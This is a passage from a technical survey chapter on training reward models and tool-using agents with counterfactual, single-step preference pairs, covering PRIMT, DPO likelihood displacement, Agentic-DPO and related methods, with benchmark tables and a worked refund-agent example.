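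The mask could instead mark every position from the pause to the end of the run. The contrast term then compares each step of the original with a step from three steps earlier in the same motion, and favours a higher score for the later one. This rewards progress, so the correct reward does better than the flat one, with a lower total (40.5 against 42.3). The paper does not specify which positions the mask marks, so the same edit can push the reward model towards either a flat reward or a steadily rising one.

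It would be safer to line up the runs first, so that position 63 of the edited run is compared with position 60 of the original. The copied steps then match exactly. What remains are the three steps of waiting and the three final steps that the edited run had no time for:

$$\Delta = \hat r(x_{98}) + \hat r(x_{99}) + \hat r(x_{100}) - 3\,\hat r(x_{\text{pause}})$$

In this pair, holding the cube is correctly preferred to waiting beside it. This preference is worth learning, and the reward model can already learn it from the ordinary preference loss, which compares only the trajectories' total rewards and doesn't require them to be aligned.

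### How well the learned rewards matched the true ones

Simulated benchmarks come with a true reward, so Wang and colleagues could measure how closely the learned reward followed it from step to step. They used the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the true reward at step $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the learned one and $\bar y$ is the average true reward. A perfect match gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Anything negative is worse than guessing the average.

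The table compares the full method with a version that trained on the counterfactuals using only the preference loss and a version that had no counterfactuals. The last column shows results for RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that gets its preference labels from a vision-language model.

| Task | No counterfactuals | Counterfactuals without auxiliary loss | Full PRIMT | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
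| PickSingleYCB (move a household object) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| DoorOpen | 0.15 | −1.19 | 0.64 | −4.72 |
| ButtonPress | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.87 | −0.61 |
| PegInsertionSide (put a peg in a hole) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| StackCube | −2.28 | −1.31 | 0.78 | −1.50 |

Without the auxiliary loss, adding counterfactuals worsened the match on PickSingleYCB and DoorOpen and improved it on the other three tasks. Adding the loss improved the match on all five tasks, by 0.19 to 2.09.

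Gains of this size are hard to explain if the edits were clean single-step changes, because the loss then only adds weight to the edited pairs. Either many of PRIMT's edits changed several steps, or the extra weight mattered much more than one would expect. An easy test is to drop the mask and multiply the preference loss on edited pairs by $1 + \lambda_{\text{cf}}$. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison, and their table of reward-learning settings doesn't give a value for $\lambda_{\text{cf}}$.

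It is also unclear why the counterfactuals made results worse on two tasks. There may have been too many of them. PRIMT allows up to 20,000 preference labels and up to five counterfactuals per trajectory, so edited pairs could outnumber ordinary ones by up to five to one if the limit covers only the ordinary labels. The reward model may then have learned traces of editing. The rewards may also have been too steep, which the consistency term would partly correct.

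I wouldn't put much weight on the negative values themselves. Preference training mostly teaches a model which steps are better, but $R^2$ also penalises errors in the spacing between rewards. If the true rewards at four steps are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the learned ones are 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the model ranks every step correctly and still has an $R^2$ of −0.56. The table also has no error bars, so we can't tell how much the values would vary between training runs.

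### What the ablations say about policies

To test whether a better reward model leads to a better policy, Wang and colleagues removed one component of PRIMT at a time on DoorOpen and PickSingleYCB, with five training runs for each version. Final performance dropped significantly without the counterfactuals, and also when they kept the counterfactuals and removed only the auxiliary loss. Without the trajectories that PRIMT generates before training, the robot learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final performance.

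These experiments are the best evidence that edited pairs help a policy, because everything else in the system stayed the same. But they cover only two of the eight tasks, both with robot arms.

According to the paper, the counterfactuals improved policies even without the auxiliary loss, though less than with it. This is odd given the previous table, where DoorOpen and PickSingleYCB are exactly the tasks on which counterfactuals without that loss made the learned reward fit the true one less well. If both results hold up, $R^2$ is a poor guide to which reward model will train the better policy. This is plausible because a policy only needs the reward to favour the right behaviour, which it can do even when the differences between reward values are quite inaccurate.

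None of the versions tests whether the edits have to be causal. A control that edited random steps by the same amount and kept the edits that lost would show how much PRIMT gains from having a language model pick the step.

### What the whole system achieved

Wang and colleagues presented PRIMT as an oral paper at NeurIPS 2025. The main results are for the full system, which also includes two judges, rules for combining their votes and 200 generated starting trajectories. They tested it on eight tasks, six for robot arms and two in which simulated robots had to stand or walk. With five runs per task, PRIMT beat every method that relied on labels from language or vision-language models. All methods trained their policies with the same algorithm and settings.

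Much of PRIMT's advantage probably comes from better labels. One of the weaker baselines used the same text and images as PRIMT, but had a single multimodal model judge both at once. In the ablations, performance also dropped sharply without PRIMT's rules for combining its separate text and image judges. The gap between PRIMT and RL-VLM-F therefore doesn't show how much the counterfactuals contributed.

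The more interesting comparison is with PrefGT, which labels ordinary pairs by adding up the benchmark's own reward and so never mislabels them. In a conference talk, Wang and colleagues said that PRIMT matches PrefGT and surpasses it on two of the eight tasks (sweeping an object into a target area and inserting a peg). Since PRIMT's own labels are sometimes wrong, something besides the labels must explain this result, but it could be the starting trajectories, the counterfactuals or both. The paper doesn't include training on true-reward labels with PRIMT's edited pairs added, which would have isolated the value of the edits when the labels are right.

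A policy trained directly on the true reward at every step did better than PRIMT on all eight tasks. The paper's wording is unclear, but PRIMT's reported shortfall seems to be 1.9 to 17.3 per cent.

PRIMT did not come as close to PrefGT on a harder task, in which two robot arms work together to fit a peg into a hole. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Average during training | At the end |
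|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 25 | 33 |
| PRIMT | 53 | 64 |
| PrefGT | 67 | 78 |

Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Policies trained in simulation were also tested on a real robot arm, with ten trials of each task. PRIMT's policies lifted a block seven times and stacked one block on another six times. Those from PrefCLM, which combines the judgements of several language models, succeeded four times and twice. By an exact test, neither difference is significant (p = 0.37 and 0.17), and pooling the two tasks gives p = 0.056. For safety, the set-up discarded any action whose turning angle or acceleration was too high. All of the reward learning took place in simulation, so the trials show that the finished policies can work on a real robot, but not that edited pairs work with data from one.

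### What it cost

The table shows the average cost of calls to GPT-4o and the average training time in each group of benchmarks.

| Method | MetaWorld | ManiSkill | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | $84, 4.3 hours | $57, 5.1 hours | $84, 4.5 hours |
| RL-SaLLM-F | $83, 5.2 hours | $55, 5.6 hours | $90, 5.2 hours |
| PRIMT | $120, 6.8 hours | $80, 7.3 hours | $124, 7.6 hours |

PRIMT cost 22 to 40 dollars more than RL-VLM-F. The extra money also paid for the second judge and the starting trajectories, so the counterfactuals probably cost less than that. PRIMT's final performance was 68 to 117 per cent higher than RL-VLM-F's, depending on the benchmark, and 19 to 109 per cent higher than RL-SaLLM-F's.

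At 5 to 10 cents each, 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000. Wang and colleagues estimated in their talk that 10,000 comparisons would take about 84 hours, at 30 seconds each. PRIMT saves on human labels by having models do the judging. A project that uses human labels could still add machine-made edits, which would cost little compared with the labels.

GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make better edits. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two tasks, PRIMT's performance fell, but less than the strongest competing method's did.

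### Related losses since PRIMT

Other researchers have since used losses that resemble parts of PRIMT's. The closest is ReCouPLe (Hwang and colleagues), which also requires one part of the reward to explain the preference and penalises differences in the rest. ReCouPLe divides the representation of the run according to the rater's stated reason, whereas PRIMT divides the run by time. A delay therefore causes no misalignment in ReCouPLe. If the reason is "because it didn't hesitate", the loss can apply to the whole run without anyone marking which steps the hesitation shifted. Both methods also keep an ordinary preference loss on the total reward.

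*DynaCF* (2026) adjusts the weight of each comparison, as PRIMT's loss effectively does for a clean single-step edit. It trains reward models for language-model answers. Before training, it builds counterfactuals using rules that change surface features of the preferred answer but preserve its main content. A comparison without a valid counterfactual keeps its original weight. Rules like these can't produce subtle mistakes, but they are easy to audit, and the weighting needs neither a mask nor matching positions. The experiments use single answers and models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work for trajectories.

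A related problem arises when a person takes over from a robot partway through a task and finishes it successfully. Ordinary reinforcement learning then credits everything that came before the success, including the robot's mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes PACT, which uses a small model of task progress to find the poor segments and then corrects their estimated values counterfactually. PACT corrects the value function, which predicts future reward, instead of a reward model. Unlike PRIMT, it learns on real robots, where the person's intervention supplies the better action, so PACT doesn't have to generate one.

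There appears to be no independent replication of PRIMT so far, so the evidence that the auxiliary loss improves a reward model comes from the group that designed it. Later papers on learning rewards with vision-language models have continued to use other methods as baselines. For example, *CoRe* (2026) includes comparisons with PrefVLM and Eureka, a method in which a language model writes the reward function as code.

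## Training a policy directly on single-step pairs

DPO lets us skip the reward model and train the agent on the pair itself. For the refund agent, the pair consists of two possible actions at step 4, after the same first three steps. If $h$ is that shared history, $a^+$ the 40-dollar refund and $a^-$ the 400-dollar one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(a^+ \mid h) - \rho(a^- \mid h)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(a \mid h) = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)}$$

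### The prefix cancels, but the suffix doesn't

Suppose we give DPO the whole of runs A and A′ instead. Steps 1 to 3 cancel, because they contain the same actions after the same histories. The email at step 5 is also identical, but in one run the agent writes it after refunding 40 dollars and in the other after refunding 400. The margin is therefore

$$\beta\big[\rho(40 \mid h) - \rho(400 \mid h)\big] + \beta\big[\rho(\text{email} \mid h, 40) - \rho(\text{email} \mid h, 400)\big]$$

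The email would also cancel out with a reward model that scores each step separately, but not with a policy, because a policy chooses each action based on the steps before it.

The second bracket is zero at the start of training, but its gradient is nonzero, so training makes the email more likely after the right refund and less likely after the wrong one. If the email alone produced a margin of 2, the loss would fall to 0.13 and the agent would be as likely as before to refund 400 dollars. This could easily happen, because an email might have 60 tokens and the amount only one or two. Dropping the suffix and training on the two actions alone, as CSO does, is safer.

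The same problem can arise within an action. Suppose a refund call lists the order number, the amount and a reason, in that order, and the edit changes the amount. The order number's terms cancel in the loss, but the reason's terms do not, because the reason follows a different amount in each version. We can avoid this by leaving the tokens after the edit out of the loss.

### The good action can become less likely

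DPO rewards only the margin between the two actions' log-probabilities. Suppose both start at −2, and training takes the right refund to −3 and the wrong one to −6. The loss falls because the margin has grown by 3, but the agent now issues the right refund 5 per cent of the time, down from 13.5 per cent. About 22 percentage points of probability have moved to other actions, which may be worse than either refund.

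This wouldn't matter for a reward model, which only has to rank the two refunds. An agent has to take the right action, and small drops in its probability compound over a run. If the probability of the right action falls from 0.9 to 0.8 at each of five steps, the chance of getting all five right falls from 0.59 to 0.33.

Pal and colleagues (2024) described this failure in *Smaug* and found it especially on datasets where the two responses differed by a small edit. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and showed that it can happen even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt and only has to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, each trained on separately.

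| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes, variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

The last row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

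A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. In this example, the vectors lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the internal state by "No" minus "Never", which is +1. That raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

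Displacement could not happen on the first update if every action had its own separately adjustable score. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) analyses that case, and its result implies that the log-probability of the preferred action rises in proportion to $1 - \pi(a^+ \mid h) + \pi(a^- \mid h)$, which is always positive. Displacement therefore comes from what the actions share inside the network, and near-identical actions share a lot. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related effect, in which an update that favours one response also raises the probability of lightly edited versions of it. The rejected action in a minimal pair is a lightly edited version of the preferred one.

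For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of the risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal states just before each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected one. Pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. If two actions differ only in their last token, $H^+$ and $H^-$ are identical and the score is zero, which is the maximum when the two sums have equal magnitude. By this measure, changing a number at the end of a tool call carries close to the highest risk of any edit.

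The effect can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss. With counterfactual pairs, however, filtering by similarity in this way could remove the pairs we set out to make.

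### Changing the loss instead of the pairs

Three changes to the loss help keep the preferred response from becoming less likely during training. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so lowering that response's probability reduces the loss by less. The third change adds a standard imitation term for the preferred response, $-\lambda \log \pi(a^+ \mid h)$.

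The table shows each loss for our example and for a second outcome in which the good action rises from −2 to −1.5 and the bad one falls to −3. We use $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty weight of 5, a factor of 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Loss | At the start | Good action fades (−3, −6) | Good action grows (−1.5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
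| DPO with imitation | 1.69 | 2.05 | 1.37 |

Plain DPO gives a lower loss to the outcome in which the good action becomes less likely. DPO-Shift gives both outcomes the same loss at this setting, and the other two give a lower loss to the outcome in which the good action becomes more likely.

There is also evidence that small edits make good training pairs. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model revise a weaker model's answers as little as possible, and treated each revision as the preferred answer. They report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved more with these pairs than with the other preference datasets they tried. They also designed losses that control whether training makes the preferred answer more likely.

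These findings are compatible because the size of the edit and the training method affect different things. A small edit determines what the model can learn from the pair by removing differences unrelated to the preference. The loss and the model's internal representations determine whether the preferred action stays likely during training. An imitation term should help when a stronger model wrote the preferred action, since making that action more likely should improve the weaker model. If both actions are mediocre, the term would train the agent to imitate a mediocre action.

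Wording alone is also a poor guide to the risk, since Razin and colleagues found that CHES identified the harmful pairs and token-based similarity measures did not. An edit near the start of a long answer can change the internal states for everything that follows, so a pair that differs there may carry less risk than one that differs only in the final number. We can check directly by recording the log-probabilities of both actions during training, because the margin alone is misleading if both fall.

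### Pairing the expert with the student

Agentic-DPO assumes that an expert's recorded action is right and pairs it with the student's most likely mistake, whereas CSO re-runs the agent to check an alternative action.

At each step of an expert run, the student proposes four actions without executing any of them. The method discards proposals that it can't parse and those equivalent to the expert's action, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments in a different order. It then pairs the expert's action with the remaining proposal to which the student gives the highest probability, or skips the step for that round if none remain. The student trains on these pairs with DPO plus an imitation term, then makes new proposals for the next round.

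Both actions follow the same history, so there is no suffix to account for. But the method treats every action that differs from the expert's as worse, even when both would work. CSO's outcome check would normally catch this error.

The two actions in a pair may also differ in format. Chen and Yuille therefore render both in the same randomly chosen style, with different tool names or a different call syntax each time. For example, one shop tool may be called `find_user_id_by_name_zip` or `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. This has much the same purpose as our label-preserving edits. Another variant inserts a mistake and its correction into the history, so the student also practises choosing the right action after an error.

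### Matching attempts at the same page

For web agents, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) suggests looking for different attempts that reached the same page. An automatic checker passes or fails every action in the logs. The procedure groups actions by web address, goal and a hash of the page's contents, then pairs each passing action with each failing one in the same group. In Verma's example, two attempts at a goal that calls for high priority reach the same form, and the passing action that selects "High" is paired with the failing one that selects "Low".

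Pairing steps from existing attempts that reach the same page requires no new runs, but the attempts may be in different situations. Suppose two attempts reach identical-looking refund forms, but the second has already paid the customer. Refunding 40 dollars is right in the first attempt and a duplicate payment in the second. The prompt in Verma's pairs contains the screenshot, the page contents and the goal, so it would not distinguish the two.

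Popular pages could also dominate the training data. A page with ten passing and ten failing actions yields 100 pairs, while a page with one of each yields only one. Capping the number of pairs per page would reduce this imbalance.

Verma recommends step pairs over whole-run pairs partly because a method called TGPO reportedly lost about 6.5 per cent of its success rate when it paired whole runs. The chapter reports no experiment of its own on the matched-page method, so it is better read as a design proposal than as evidence that the method works.

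### When the histories differ

After two runs diverge, their later steps no longer share a history, so comparing those steps requires choosing which history to use.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, compare complete runs of a phone agent. Annotators performed each of 151 tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as a user who puts convenience first. The privacy run might refuse a permission or log out at the end, so the two often differ in length. Their method, TIPO, lines up the runs and fills gaps with a placeholder that means "no action". The loss for each position is

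$$L_t = \log\big(1 + e^{-m_t \alpha_t z_t}\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\Delta s_t}{\Delta_{\max}}, 0, 1\Big)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_t$ is the ordinary DPO margin for the two actions at that position. The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on $\Delta s_t$, the difference in how well the two actions fit the user's privacy preference. With $\gamma = 2$, a step with half the maximum difference gets a weight of 0.25. The gate $m_t$ is 0 if the preferred action is a placeholder, so the agent never learns to output one.

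TIPO scores both actions in the same context, which is correct at the step where the runs first diverge. After that, at least one action may not fit the context. For example, a step that responds to a permission dialog makes little sense if the dialog never appeared. The weights reduce this problem by leaving out steps unrelated to privacy, but the two actions in a remaining pair can still have different histories.

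Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, keep each action with the history in which it was taken. They match similar steps from a successful and an unsuccessful run, and count two steps as more similar if they contain the same action. A matched pair can therefore contain the same action twice. If both runs read the refund policy, training makes reading it more likely in one history and less likely in the other, even if it was equally useful in both. The method may still help when the histories differ in a way that matters, but its pairs do not isolate the choice of action.

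A mismatch between a reply and its context is sometimes useful. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated each online discussion twice, changing only whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. At each later turn, they treated the reply from the constructive discussion as preferred and the reply from the hostile one as rejected. They scored both replies in the context of the hostile discussion to teach the agent to stay civil after reading hostile messages. If they had scored each reply in the discussion it came from, the agent could have learned to match the tone of the discussion.

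For the refund agent, we could simulate the same customer with and without insults, then train the agent to give the insulting customer the reply it gave the polite one. That reply may answer a message the insulting customer never sent, so a reviewer should check that it still makes sense, particularly if the conversations diverged several turns earlier.

### Task success

The best evidence on task success comes from τ-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an online shop. Chen and Yuille compared methods on three sizes of Qwen3.5, with three training runs for each. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that runs complete tasks in groups and learns from which attempts succeed.

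| Method | 2 billion parameters (%) | 4 billion (%) | 9 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| Imitation with varied formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| ETO (pairs of whole runs) | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Agentic-DPO and GRPO were effectively tied on the largest model, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 2.5 points. But an Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. ETO's standard deviation on that model was 11.8 points, which suggests that training on whole-run pairs was much less reliable.

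It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the comparison between actions. Chen and Yuille set $\beta$ to 0.008 and the weight of the imitation term, $\lambda$, to 0.5. By their formula, the DPO and imitation terms contribute to the average first update in the ratio $\beta/2$ to $\lambda$, or 0.004 to 0.5. Agentic-DPO also skips steps where the student proposes nothing different from the expert, so the imitation term concentrates on the steps the student finds hard. The paper's ablations don't include imitation on those steps without the DPO term, which would show how much the rejected actions add.

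Adding DPO without the imitation term lowered scores on StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool use. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 83.4 per cent after imitation with varied formats, 72.5 per cent after adding DPO alone, and 90.9 per cent after adding DPO with the imitation term. Gemma3-4B followed the same pattern, scoring 72.4, 62.5 and 76.5 per cent. The drop without the imitation term is what we would expect if the good actions had become less likely, although accuracy alone can't confirm that.

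Lin and colleagues also found that plain DPO could make an agent worse. They measured how fully the agent reproduced the actions that suited each kind of user, and it scored 36.9 after imitation, 31.9 after plain DPO and 46.2 after TIPO. For privacy-first users, plain DPO reduced both the protective actions they wanted (from 35.6 to 28.2) and the convenience actions they didn't (from 37.0 to 14.8), which again resembles displacement. TIPO scored 38.9 with only the weights and 35.5 with only the gate, so it needed both to reach its full score.

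TIPO scored 65.6 per cent on what the paper calls success, barely above DPO's 65.3. That figure measures how many steps match a reference run, so an agent could score well and still fail the task. With TIPO, the agent behaved differently for the two kinds of user on 66.7 per cent of tasks, up from 59.3 per cent with DPO. The published percentages fit a test set of 27 tasks, which would make this a difference of two tasks.

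Training with DPO on pairs from constructive discussions roughly halved the average rise in toxicity caused by a hostile first reply, from 0.130 to 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst replies improved less, with the 95th percentile falling from 0.90 to 0.78. Removing hostile content from the agents' transcript and memory worked much better even without DPO, reducing the average rise to 0.011 and the 95th percentile to 0.14. The same toxicity classifier selected the training pairs and scored the results, so human ratings would be a useful check.

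### Repeated rounds and unfamiliar tasks

More rounds don't always help. With Agentic-DPO, the 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds on StableToolBench and then began to overfit. The 9-billion-parameter model performed best after one round and mostly stayed at that level. CSO was similarly stable after its second round. A small agent therefore probably needs a held-out test after every round, while a larger one may need only one or two rounds.

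Chen and Yuille also trained the largest model on one collection of tool calls and tested it on another, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. On the leaderboard's user-contributed tools, the untrained model scored 56.1 per cent, imitation reduced this to 51.5, and Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2. The gain is small, but training on pairs avoided the drop caused by imitation.

Agentic-DPO also performed well when tools were renamed, arguments were reordered or irrelevant tools were added, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In the main results, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 85.5 per cent on altered tasks, compared with 81.1 for imitation with varied formats. The breakdown by type of change should average to the same figures, but it gives about 87 and 61 per cent. The advantage could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 26 points.

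These tests still use other people's benchmarks and simulated customers. Once deployed, a student will also reach situations that no expert run contains, and Agentic-DPO can't make pairs for those. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, it needs to recover, but an expert who always opens the right one never shows how. The inserted mistakes give the student some practice, though a program generates them rather than the student itself.

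The most important missing comparison is between minimal edits and other same-state pairs. Neither Agentic-DPO nor CSO minimises the difference between its two actions, so their results support training on single steps more than they support small edits. A fair test would train two agents from the same failed steps, with the same number of pairs, the same imitation term and the same outcome check. One agent would learn from the expert's full action, and the other from the smallest successful correction to the student's action. Recording the probability of the good action during training would show whether smaller edits cause more displacement, and whether the imitation term is enough to prevent it.
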